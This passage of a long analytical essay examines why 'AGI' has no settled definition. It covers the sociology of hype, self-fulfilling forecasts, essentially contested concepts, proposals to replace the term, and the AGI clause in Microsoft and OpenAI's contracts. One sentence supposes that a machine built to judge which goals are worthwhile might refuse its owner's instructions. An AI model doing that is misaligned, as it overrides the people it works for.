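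There is some tension between the last two steps. A promise with no date or specification could not become a requirement, because nobody could be late in delivering it. In AI, the distant goal is vague, but many of the commitments people make in its name are specific. Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centers in the United States, has sites, suppliers and bills to pay regardless of how AGI is defined.

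Even so, promises often fail. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, through two decades of documents, interviews with specialists and focus groups with the public. They insist on separating what people say about the future from what then happens, because "the past is littered with failed futures". They also describe how people commonly revise earlier expectations to fit what happened. If people do the same with AGI, its definition could change without anyone deciding to change it.

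### Who doubts a technology least

MacKenzie (1998) argued in *The Certainty Trough* that the people with the fewest doubts about a technology are those at a middle distance from it, who are committed to it but do not produce the knowledge about it, such as the officials who run a weapons program. People who build and test the technology have moderate doubts, because they know how messy the results were. People who distrust the institutions behind it, or who favor a rival technology, have the most doubts. MacKenzie drew this pattern as a curve, and had developed the idea in his earlier research on the accuracy of nuclear missiles.

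In AI, the middle distance would include many investors, ministers and executives who buy AI systems. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, reports a contrast that loosely fits this pattern. In a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Yet belief that AGI was near seemed to be spreading among the public.

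But the heads of the leading laboratories are about as close to the technology as anyone, and they have been among the most confident. They also have the most to sell, so their confidence could come from what they know or from what they need other people to believe. MacKenzie's curve doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it describes how sure people are, not how often they are right.

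### Moore's law as a promise that worked

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for a decade, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, describes how the observation became a plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for technology roadmaps, and companies, investors and governments used the roadmaps to plan research years ahead.

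Moore called Moore's law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that did not keep to the predicted pace would fall behind. A designer working on a chip due in three years would assume the density that the roadmap gave for that year. The companies that made the production machines and the lenses for them then had to have suitable products ready in time. Any of these companies could lose orders by being late. This fits Van Lente's account of how promises become requirements.

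Moore's law differs from the promise of AGI, though, because anyone could check it by counting the components on a chip. If the industry missed the target, everyone would know by how much.

A shared target could not make transistors smaller by itself. Expectations help explain why so many engineers worked on the same problem to the same schedule, but the engineers succeeded because the physics of silicon and light made it possible. Other promises have attracted plenty of money and produced little. AI Now Institute recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the US government spent about a billion dollars on broad advances in AI. Its backers hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would get ahead. The program failed to meet even its own goals. The sociology of expectations is much better at explaining how both efforts attracted money and people than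 why only one of them worked.

### A forecast that affects its own accuracy

Forecasts of AGI may also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. A small invented model makes the effect easier to see. Suppose a respected institute publishes a probability $p$ that a certain machine will exist by 2035, and that the true probability then becomes

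$$q = 0.2 + 0.5p$$

The 0.2 is the chance if the institute publishes a probability of zero. The 0.5 is the strength of investors' reaction to the forecast. They spend more when the forecast is higher, so each extra 10 percentage points in it adds 5 points to the true chance.

| Published probability | True probability afterward | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 too low |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 too low |
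| 0.4 | 0.4 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 too high |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 too high |

Only a forecast of 0.4 is accurate, since it is the only solution of $p = 0.2 + 0.5p$. An institute that publishes 0.8 makes the machine more likely, but its forecast is still too high because the true probability is only 0.6. If it then corrects its forecast to 0.6, the true probability falls to 0.5, and if it publishes 0.5, the true probability falls to 0.45. Each correction halves the forecast's distance from 0.4.

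The idea goes back to two papers from 1954, one by Herbert Simon on election polls and the other by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on predictions of social and economic events. Both papers show that a public prediction can be accurate even if people react to it. As long as the true probability changes without sudden jumps when the published one changes, at least one published probability will be correct. On a graph of the true probability against the published one, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0, and ends on or below it, because none is above 1, so without jumps it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

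Reactions can also work against a forecast. If a warning about a dangerous machine leads governments to restrict the research, the formula might be $q = 0.9 - 0.5p$, and the correct forecast would be 0.6. In the extreme case where $q = p$, any forecast the institute publishes is correct, so its influence would give it a perfect record whether or not it understood AI.

The model assumes that everyone agrees on what the machine is. If the question is about “AGI” instead, a forecast can have two effects that lead more people to say in 2035 that AGI has arrived. It may attract money and researchers, who build a system that meets the original conditions. Or it may put people under pressure to announce AGI on time, so that they accept looser conditions for a system they already have. Only in the second case does the forecast come true because the meaning of AGI has changed, and a forecaster can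 guard against that by writing down the conditions before publishing the probability.

### Deep hype

Ordinary hype tends to be short-lived because people expect too much of a product and are disappointed when they use it. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI hype is different, and calls it *deep hype*. Its promoters promise to transform civilization at some undefined time in the future, so hardly anybody can check the promise now, and people never experience the disappointment that usually ends a hype cycle.

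He finds nine areas of uncertainty that help sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. People fill these gaps with what he calls *sociotechnical fictions*, imagined technologies that they present with the authority of science as already on their way.

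Belsunces Gonçalves illustrates his argument with predicted dates. In 2011 Shane Legg gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. In September 2024 Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be “a few thousand days” away. A month later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke of 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that such statements make AGI seem both near and far away, which is useful to the companies because investors have to act at once but nobody can yet complain that AGI has not arrived.

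This kind of promise suits venture capital, which funds risky young companies. Most of a fund's investments may fail, so a few enormous successes have to pay for the rest. A small chance of a gigantic market can therefore be worth more to the fund than a safe but modest business. Belsunces Gonçalves points to OpenAI's April 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion, which he calls the largest ever for a private technology company. Investors put in money even though there was no agreed definition of AGI.

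His paper is theoretical. He works from statements and documents by well-known figures but gives no rule for choosing them, so he can show that such statements exist but not how typical they are. He writes that the shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but he doesn't compare the dates of the forecasts with those of the funding. He also places an open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments after a US Senate hearing in May 2023, though the letter appeared in March.

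Some of Belsunces Gonçalves's examples are also easier to check than his theory suggests. The Legg forecast he quotes gives a year and a probability, but the quoted version doesn't specify what would count as AGI. Uncertainty about what AGI is therefore protects these promises from being proved wrong more than uncertainty about when it will arrive does.

### How two essays make AGI seem inevitable

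*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines how executives write about the future. Its main concept is the *sociotechnical imaginary*, which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim defined as “collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures” that people expect to reach through science and technology. Jasanoff and Kim developed the concept to compare countries. The US government, for example, promoted nuclear power through its “Atoms for Peace” program. Barkett argues that AI companies now promote such visions without having to answer to voters.

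He compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, two essays from the autumn of 2024. Altman's is about a thousand words long, and Amodei's is about ten times that. He thinks Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, but he finds the same four rhetorical operations in both essays.

Barkett calls one of these operations *self-exemption*, in which a writer distances himself from grand prophecy and then makes grand prophecies of his own. Amodei says he dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan, cure most mental illness and help liberal democracy win for good. Another operation, *teleological naturalization*, presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age,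 and sums up decades of disputed research and investment decisions as "deep learning worked". Amodei writes that AI will help people get more quickly to where humanity "was already headed".

The remaining two operations deal with risk and with the companies' own interests. In *qualified acknowledgment*, a writer concedes a problem without changing the argument. Altman admits that AI will change jobs but compares worried workers to lamplighters, whose trade nobody now misses. In *implicit indispensability*, a writer describes a future that people can reach only with the help of companies like his, but doesn't mention competitors, revenue or investors. In both essays, "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company.

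Barkett argues that the companies' position pushes them toward this kind of writing. The two competitors had good reasons to sound different, given their different cultures and attitudes to risk, but their essays were similar underneath. He accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity. He also acknowledges that he studied how the essays work, not how readers received them, so he cannot tell whether they persuaded anyone.

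Barkett's sample of two essays is small, and some of his readings are open to dispute. He counts a concession as genuine only if it limits the claims that follow. Amodei lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent machine, such as the speed of experiments and a shortage of data. He then estimates that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, though he says he is open to a figure of 1,000 years. Barkett thinks the list mainly makes the estimate look like the result of a calculation. But a reader could equally say that the list did limit Amodei's claim, since he settled on the lower number.

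Amodei's essay also mostly uses the term “powerful AI” instead of AGI, and all four operations work just as well with that phrase. Barkett may therefore have learned more about how executives promise a transforming technology than about the word AGI, and dropping the word would not stop executives from making those promises.

### What the promise can justify

Hanna and Bender, like the AI Now Institute, are more concerned with what people use the promise of AGI to justify. Both cite former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who played down the effect of data centers on the climate because he expected AI to do more about climate change than people would. The AI Now Institute calls AGI “the argument to end all other arguments”. Someone promoting an ordinary technical fix has to explain how it would work, but someone promoting AGI can put off the explanation until the machine exists, even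 though the spending and pollution start now.

AI Now Institute also thinks the promise of AGI protects the companies already in the lead. If AGI depends on ever more computing power, investors have a reason to keep paying for it, and most of the benefit goes to the few companies that own the chips and data centers. The institute thinks warnings that AGI might destroy humanity can also help these companies, because they make current systems sound more powerful than they are. AI experts have also become the authorities on how jobs such as nursing and teaching should change, instead of the people who know those jobs well.

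Hanna and Bender see the same pattern in politics, arguing that promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate removed the ban a few weeks later by 99 votes to 1, so the promises influenced legislators less than Hanna and Bender feared.

Neither text tests its claims systematically. Hanna and Bender wrote an opinion piece, and AI Now Institute built its critique from press reports, company statements and surveys. The examples are real, but the writers chose them because they fit their arguments. Testing Hanna and Bender's claim that definitions of AGI mostly suit the people who offer them would require comparing many definitions with the interests of the people behind them, including people with nothing to gain.

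### Self-serving claims can be true

The main reply to all of these critics is that a promise can serve the person who makes it and still be correct. Moore's law served Intel, and chips did become denser. Barkett accepts this, and writes that he isn't claiming Altman and Amodei are wrong about what AGI will mean.

A company's interests do affect how much its statements count as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that some machine will exist within five years, and then hears a company say that it will. If the company was 90 percent likely to say so whether or not it was true, she learns nothing from the statement and should stay at 30 percent. If the company was 90 percent likely to say so if it was true but only 60 percent likely if it was false, she should move up to about 39 percent. She has no reason in either case to go below 30 percent. A speaker's bias is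 a reason to ignore what he says and look at other evidence, but it is not evidence that he is wrong.

Much of the other evidence has gone against the people who expected AI to disappoint. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts of AI capabilities from 2024 and 2025 and found that many were too low. Sarma and colleagues report that surveys of experts, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for AGI. If these methods were fully independent, their agreement would be good evidence that the forecasters were responding to the technology and not to sales talk. But Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes.

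The critics have made their position harder to defend by questioning both what AGI means and whether it can be built. AI Now Institute complains that nobody has a clear definition of AGI, but also cites a survey in which most researchers doubted that current methods would lead to it. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI poorly defined, but also says that it works as a fiction precisely because it is not technically feasible. If the term has no clear meaning, nobody can show that AGI is impossible. The surveyed researchers must have had some meaning in mind, but not necessarily the same one.

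A critic can avoid this problem by naming something specific that machines will not be able to do, but that is a forecast, and many such forecasts have failed in recent years. The claim about the word "AGI" is much easier to defend, because faster progress in AI does not determine which achievements should count as AGI or who should decide.

### What would count against the narrative view

Some versions of the narrative view are hard to test because they can explain almost anything. In the theory of deep hype, an early date for AGI creates urgency and a late one avoids accountability, and hopeful and frightening statements are both hype. It is hard to think of anything an executive could say about AGI that would count against the theory. To be testable, it has to predict that some statements will be more common than others.

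Researchers could test the claim about funding cycles by collecting every public statement about AGI by the heads of the main companies over several years. People who did not know the dates of the statements could then record how soon each speaker expected AGI and how strictly the speaker defined it. If the narrative view is right, the expected dates should move closer, or the definitions should become looser, when a company needs money or would gain from announcing AGI. If the statements followed the results of new models regardless of the company's finances, that would count against the view. Because companies often raise money just after releasing a good model, it would help to compare companies that released similar models when only one of them was looking for investors.

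Essays by people with no company to promote would test Barkett's explanation better than the comparison he suggests, which is with other leading companies such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Those companies are in much the same position as OpenAI and Anthropic, so finding the four operations there would not show that the position was the cause. If university scientists who write about the future of AI also deny that they are making prophecies, appeal to the march of history and dismiss the risks, these are probably just habits of the genre.

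The narrative view would also be less plausible if a company published an exact definition of AGI and kept to it when that was expensive, or if competitors and critics with opposite interests regularly agreed on which systems met it.

The early history of the term rules out the strongest version of the view. Belsunces Gonçalves credits the term to Goertzel and Pennachin and traces the idea to financial and political agendas more than to scientific progress. But Gubrud and Goertzel's group each came up with the phrase years before any large company adopted it. Commercial interests may explain why the term spread after OpenAI adopted it, and perhaps why companies have since revised its meaning, but they do not explain why anyone wanted such a term.

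## The case for treating AGI as a contested concept or dropping it

Gubrud and Goertzel may have wanted the term simply because they expected general machine intelligence to be an important achievement and needed a name for it. On the third view, the importance attached to that achievement is also why the dispute has lasted. Calling a system AGI describes what it can do and also credits it with achieving something important. People who agree on what the system can do may still disagree on whether it deserves that credit. Neither better tests nor finding out who profits from each definition would settle that disagreement.

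### Concepts that people cannot stop disputing

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) asked why people argue endlessly about whether something is a work of art or a democracy. People who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils at least agree on what "painted in oils" means, but people who disagree about whether it is a work of art don't agree on what "work of art" means. Gallie thought that some of these disputes can't be ended by argument but are still genuine, because each side has respectable reasons for its use of the word.

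His main example is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. The championship has no scoring, no judge and no end to the season, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and another on spin. At any moment one team has the most supporters, and everybody can admit this, but the other teams' supporters still insist that their own team is the true champion.

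Gallie listed the conditions that make a concept "essentially contested" in this way. General intelligence meets most of them.

| Condition | In the championship | In general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The word credits someone with a valued achievement | Playing the game best | Yes: calling a machine intelligent is usually praise |
| The achievement has several parts | Speed, direction, height, spin | Yes: reasoning, memory, learning and others |
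| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Speed first, or direction first | Yes: Chollet puts efficient learning first, and OpenAI's charter puts paid work first |
| The achievement can change in ways nobody can predict | A new alley favors a different style | Yes: chess counted for less after Deep Blue |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word | Supporters try to convert each other | Mostly: researchers do, but many casual users assume that everyone means the same thing |

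Gallie considered the objection that the teams might only imagine they are playing the same game, when one is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight. "Champions" would then be a confusing name for two separate achievements. He replied that the teams share a game if they all learned it by imitating the same *exemplar*, an earlier team or tradition whose play they accept as the right way to play. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, describes the exemplar as "a common ancestor each claims to represent truly".

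The human mind is the obvious exemplar for AGI, and Hendrycks and Chollet both start from it, though they emphasize different aspects. But Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without mentioning people, and Goertzel called the human level arbitrary. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, leaves open whether AGI has a shared exemplar. It borrows only Gallie's prediction that more evidence about what systems can do will not end the argument by itself.

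The missing exemplar affects whether people should keep one term and argue about its meaning. They have a reason to do so if they are all trying to reproduce the same thing. Otherwise, AGI is several concepts with one name, and giving each its own name would end much of the argument. The two engineers who disagreed about Ledger could say "AGI by wages" and "AGI by abilities", and they would have little left to argue about unless something else, such as a contract or a headline, depended on which of them could use "AGI" without a qualifier.

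AGI also differs from art and democracy because a capable enough machine would end most of the dispute over what counts. A machine that outperformed every person at every task would meet nearly every definition based on behavior. The remaining objections would come from people who also require something internal, such as consciousness.

### Where values enter a definition

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, trace the disagreement to what people value. They call intelligence a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. They then sort definitions of AGI by the choices that evidence alone cannot settle.

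Anyone defining AGI has to choose which work counts. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, and Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Neither standard counts unpaid work. Anyone defining AGI also has to choose whether it needs a body. Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar home and make coffee, while *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, though they are no harder to test than other tasks.

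Definitions also differ over whose intelligence a machine has to match. Most compare it with one person, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers the combined problem-solving ability of all humanity. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as only the ability to achieve goals, so a machine that turned the world into paperclips could be extremely intelligent. A broader definition could also include judging which goals are worth pursuing. A machine built to meet that definition might refuse its owner's instructions, and whether anyone should want such a machine is a question about values.

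Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which tasks are chosen. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that large language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Those models were unreliable at arithmetic and sticking to facts, so the two writers were assuming that these abilities were less important. But Gary Marcus considered logical and mathematical reasoning essential.

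Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find that even definitions that seem neutral reflect values. Morris's group offered *Levels of AGI* as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. But the best language for one of these purposes may not be the best for another, and people who fear human extinction will want to track different things from people who worry about present harms.

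Values can guide the choice of a definition without affecting whether a system meets it. Doctors decide what counts as high blood pressure partly by asking when treatment is worthwhile, but a nurse can still measure a patient's pressure accurately. The taxonomy is therefore compatible with most of the technical view. It conflicts only with the view that one definition is correct regardless of purpose, and Chollet, for one, had already said that his own definition was not.

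The paper also argues that the people who will live with AI should help decide what it is for, perhaps through citizens' assemblies. Publishing the assumptions behind a definition would not be enough, because few people could work out what a technical choice would mean for them. The paper compares AGI with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for which developed nations wrote 89 percent of government reviews of the summary for policymakers.

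### Six traps

A larger group went further a year later. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list six "traps" that they think AGI makes worse:

- *Illusion of consensus*: researchers use the same word and assume that they have the same goal.
- *Supercharging bad science*: when the goal is vague, almost any result can look like progress. A team may try many things, notice that a model does well at one of them, and present this as if it had confirmed a hypothesis.
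- *Presuming value-neutrality*: people treat a social or political choice as a technical one.
- *Goal lottery*: a goal wins because of money, luck or fashion. The group's example is the race for top benchmark scores, and it suspects that even ARC, which Chollet designed to reward something better, has added to the race.
- *Generality debt*: developers call a system general and put off deciding what it is for. The group counts eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of data and success on unfamiliar problems.
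- *Normalized exclusion*: the communities that AI will affect, and experts in the fields it will enter, have little say in its goals.

The group wants researchers to name specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more people help choose. It concedes that a better definition of AGI might avoid the traps. But the group thinks people like AGI as a goal largely because it promises a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. The group also thinks the word now has so many utopian and apocalyptic associations that careful researchers can no longer control how others understand it.

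The point about associations is a good reason to keep the word out of research plans, because it applies however well somebody defines AGI. The evidence for the traps is weaker. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that all six exist in AI research unrelated to AGI, and they do not compare the two kinds of research to see how much difference AGI makes. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", but people disagree about that at least as much as they do about AGI.

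### Why AGI may not be a milestone

In their May 2025 AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and the bomb changed the world almost at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

They sort definitions into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each. Definitions based on impact, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, describe the state of the world, so nobody can test in a laboratory whether a system meets them. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether people allow it to run experiments on patients. Definitions based on a system's internal workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, are hard to check, and AI may transform the economy long before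 it is humanlike in every way. Definitions based on behavior usually become benchmarks, and developers can train a system to beat a benchmark without making it useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate *capability*, which belongs to the system, from *power*, which depends on what people let the system do. They criticize Amodei's description of "powerful AI" for mixing the two. Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, but a system can order materials and direct experiments only if somebody gives it access. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no level of capability marks the moment when people lose control.

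Their case against treating an announcement of AGI as an event is convincing, since the same system could prompt an announcement from one company and not from another. Their claim that AGI would have no immediate effects is more of a forecast, based on the decades that electricity, computers and the internet took to spread through the economy. The one exception they allow is AI that improves AI research, which might cause sudden jumps. But they argue that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, so a system could have it without meeting a definition, or meet a definition without having it. That is a reason to monitor the automation of AI research directly, whether or not the systems doing it are called AGI.

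An announcement can also have immediate effects if people have agreed in advance that it will, as OpenAI and Microsoft had.

### Replacing AGI with adaptability

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) propose that the field aim for superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. A system has SAI if it can learn to outperform people at anything they do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns something new.

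Goldfeder and colleagues begin by denying that people are general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, they argue, but he is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program, and people think he is good only because they compare him with other people. Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

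They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and find that the well-known ones all fail. They argue that Chollet's and Hendrycks's definitions are inconsistent because both call human abilities general. This is mostly an objection to the word, and a word can stay useful after its literal meaning proves wrong. Physicists kept "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they had split one. The group replies that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think human intelligence is general may settle for imitating it.

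The claim that true generality is not feasible rests on the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to predict a third. One rule is to continue the pattern, predicting 0 after 00, 1 after 11, 0 after 01 and 1 after 10. This rule is right for four of the eight possible three-digit sequences: 000, 111, 010 and 101. A rule that always predicts the opposite digit is right for the other four, so neither rule is better over all eight.

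But the eight sequences need not be equally common. If patterns continue nine times out of ten, the sensible rule is right 90 percent of the time and the perverse one 10 percent. The theorem is still true, but it no longer helps anyone choose between the rules.

Most possible problems also have no pattern to learn, so nobody needs to solve them. Of all sequences of 100 binary digits, fewer than one in a million can come from a program more than 20 digits shorter than the sequence, because too few short programs exist. A learner that does well in a world with regularities loses only performance on noise. Legg and Hutter's formula similarly avoids the theorem's assumption by giving simple environments more weight.

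In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes more carefully from the same theorems that calling a system general means nothing until someone specifies the tasks and how often each comes up. This would make AGI relative to a set of tasks, but not impossible.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on averages: a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but someone who learns to read can use that skill in thousands of tasks. They accept that learning one task can help with related ones, but point out that unrelated tasks can interfere with each other. They expect a specialist to beat any system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry. They may be right, but the theorems do not prove it, and it would need to be tested experimentally.

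### Does unevenness make AGI meaningless?

Another reason to drop the term is that AI systems are so uneven. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who coauthored Hendrycks's definition, doubts that AGI will be the next big breakthrough, because AI has "jagged intelligence", strong in some areas and weak in others. This unevenness makes it hard to say when a system is "about as intelligent as a person".

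Uneven performance is not a problem, however, for a definition that requires expert performance at every task on a list. A system that is superhuman at 99 tasks and below expert level at one does not meet the definition. Its worst result determines whether it qualifies, as with Hendrycks's threshold of 100 percent. Majumdar proves that if the mix of tasks could be anything, the highest average score that can be guaranteed for a system is its score on its worst task. He thinks this makes a worst-task standard a poor one, because adding a single task can turn a pass into a fail. That is a good reason to settle the list in advance, but it doesn't make the standard incoherent.

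The definition of SAI also requires a system to exceed people at any task they can do, though it gives the system time to learn. Supporters of SAI therefore cannot object to a definition just because it covers "every task". The problem with so strict a standard is that a system might do most of the world's work for years without meeting it.

### Why a new name may not help

The definition of SAI leaves as much room for argument as the charter's does. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", but leave others to decide whether this means economic value, social agreement or something else. They also don't say how fast a system must learn. A company could choose its own list of useful tasks and its own time limit for learning them, and so announce SAI whenever it liked.

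Critics who treat AGI as a narrative could also ask who benefits from the new term. Its proponents say it points toward self-supervised learning (learning from unlabeled data) and world models (internal simulations that a system uses to plan), both of which LeCun has promoted for years. This doesn't count against the proposal, but changing the term has not separated the goal from the interests of the people who set it.

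Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that "human-level AI", "strong AI" and "superintelligence" all attract similar disputes. Trump's order has since extended "superintelligence" to ordinary software. A replacement for "AGI" is more likely to keep its meaning if it names something narrow, such as the share of a company's AI research that machines do unaided, but a term that narrow would not name a goal for the whole field.

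### Keeping the term by agreement

The other remedy is to keep the word and openly decide what it will mean. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves a purpose. One of his examples was "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because they could make more generalizations about the animals it covered. Carnap asked that the new concept be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and as simple as possible. On this approach, people can judge a definition of AGI by how well it serves its purpose, without having to discover what AGI really is.

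The job that Aguilera Briones has in mind is settling public claims that AGI has arrived. He scores each type of definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- *Test*: could independent people run a test and get the same result?
- *Breadth*: does the definition require success across different areas, fixed in advance?
- *Autonomy*: does it say whether the system must act on its own?
- *Comparison*: does it say exactly whom or what the system has to match?
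- *Stability*: will a result still mean the same thing after someone revises the test?

He does not add up the scores, because a total would hide the differences. He then applies each type of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks.

| Type of definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Are the systems AGI? |
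|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if people accept the choice of tasks |
| Does economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence that AI is replacing labor |
| Reaches a level on a scale (*Levels of AGI*) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
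| Matches a profile of human abilities (Hendrycks) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learns new skills efficiently (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Rejects any single definition | Low | – | – | – | – | Declines to answer |

The claim is persuasive largely because of the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks's definition uses the same standard but requires a system to match such an adult in everything, whereas the claim is based only on the tasks at which the system does better.

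Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and says nobody has tested whether other people would give the same scores. Some of the verdicts may be out of date. The "no" under Chollet's definition relied on a best competition result of 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored far higher on that benchmark's successor. The low scores in the top row are weaker evidence than they seem, because he wrote that definition himself by combining common phrases. His criteria also give no basis for choosing between Hendrycks's and Chollet's definitions, which get identical scores though they measure different things.

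A separate audit covers who wrote a definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. OpenAI wrote the charter definition, could gain from either announcing AGI or delaying it, and named nobody to certify it. ARC's designers publish and explain each new version, but they still control the tasks. Aguilera Briones doesn't treat an interest as proof that a definition is wrong, so he can use the best part of the narrative view without guessing at anyone's motives.

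He is particularly concerned about countries that adopt definitions written elsewhere. Nineteen Latin American countries produce about 6.6 percent of the world's output but receive only 1.12 percent of its investment in AI, and they have little influence over the standards their own regulators may use. He wants such countries to be able to challenge a definition and refuse a revision, even if they never write a definition themselves. He acknowledges that his own research program would benefit if people adopted this idea.

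His scores also depend on the purpose he chose. A forecaster needs a definition linked to measurable trends. A safety regulator may prefer one that sometimes gives a false alarm, because a late warning could be much worse. A single convention is unlikely to suit both, so in practice this remedy probably means using several definitions, each labeled with its purpose.

Someone also needs the authority to get a convention adopted. After the International Astronomical Union voted in 2006 on what counts as a planet, textbooks stopped calling Pluto one, even though some astronomers objected. AI has no comparable body, and the companies that would have to accept its rulings already have their own definitions.

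## What happened when contracts, courts and laws relied on the term

OpenAI and Microsoft could settle a definition of AGI between themselves, without a ruling from an international body. From 2019 to April 2026, they had an agreement under which some of Microsoft's rights would end when OpenAI reached AGI. They changed who would decide whether that had happened and how much depended on the decision, and reportedly changed the test as well, before dropping AGI from their terms.

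### A license for "pre-AGI technologies"

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology. The arrangement did not cover AGI.

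Brockman's announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person. The contract used a different definition, which became public as a trial exhibit in 2026. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes that definition, and its wording is almost identical to the charter's. A machine could master physics, law and music but still be unable to do most paid work, so it could meet the announcement's definition without meeting the contract's.

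According to The Information, OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access if it judged that the AI could outsmart humans. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

Court documents reviewed by GeekWire also support this. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, told colleagues around the start of 2018 that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected Microsoft to profit mainly from Azure, its cloud computing service. Microsoft also had an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. The clause therefore seemed to be a small concession for Microsoft, and it let OpenAI take a large investor's money without promising that investor AGI.

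### The $100 billion test

Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Microsoft was already building products on OpenAI's models, so losing access to them would have been a serious problem.

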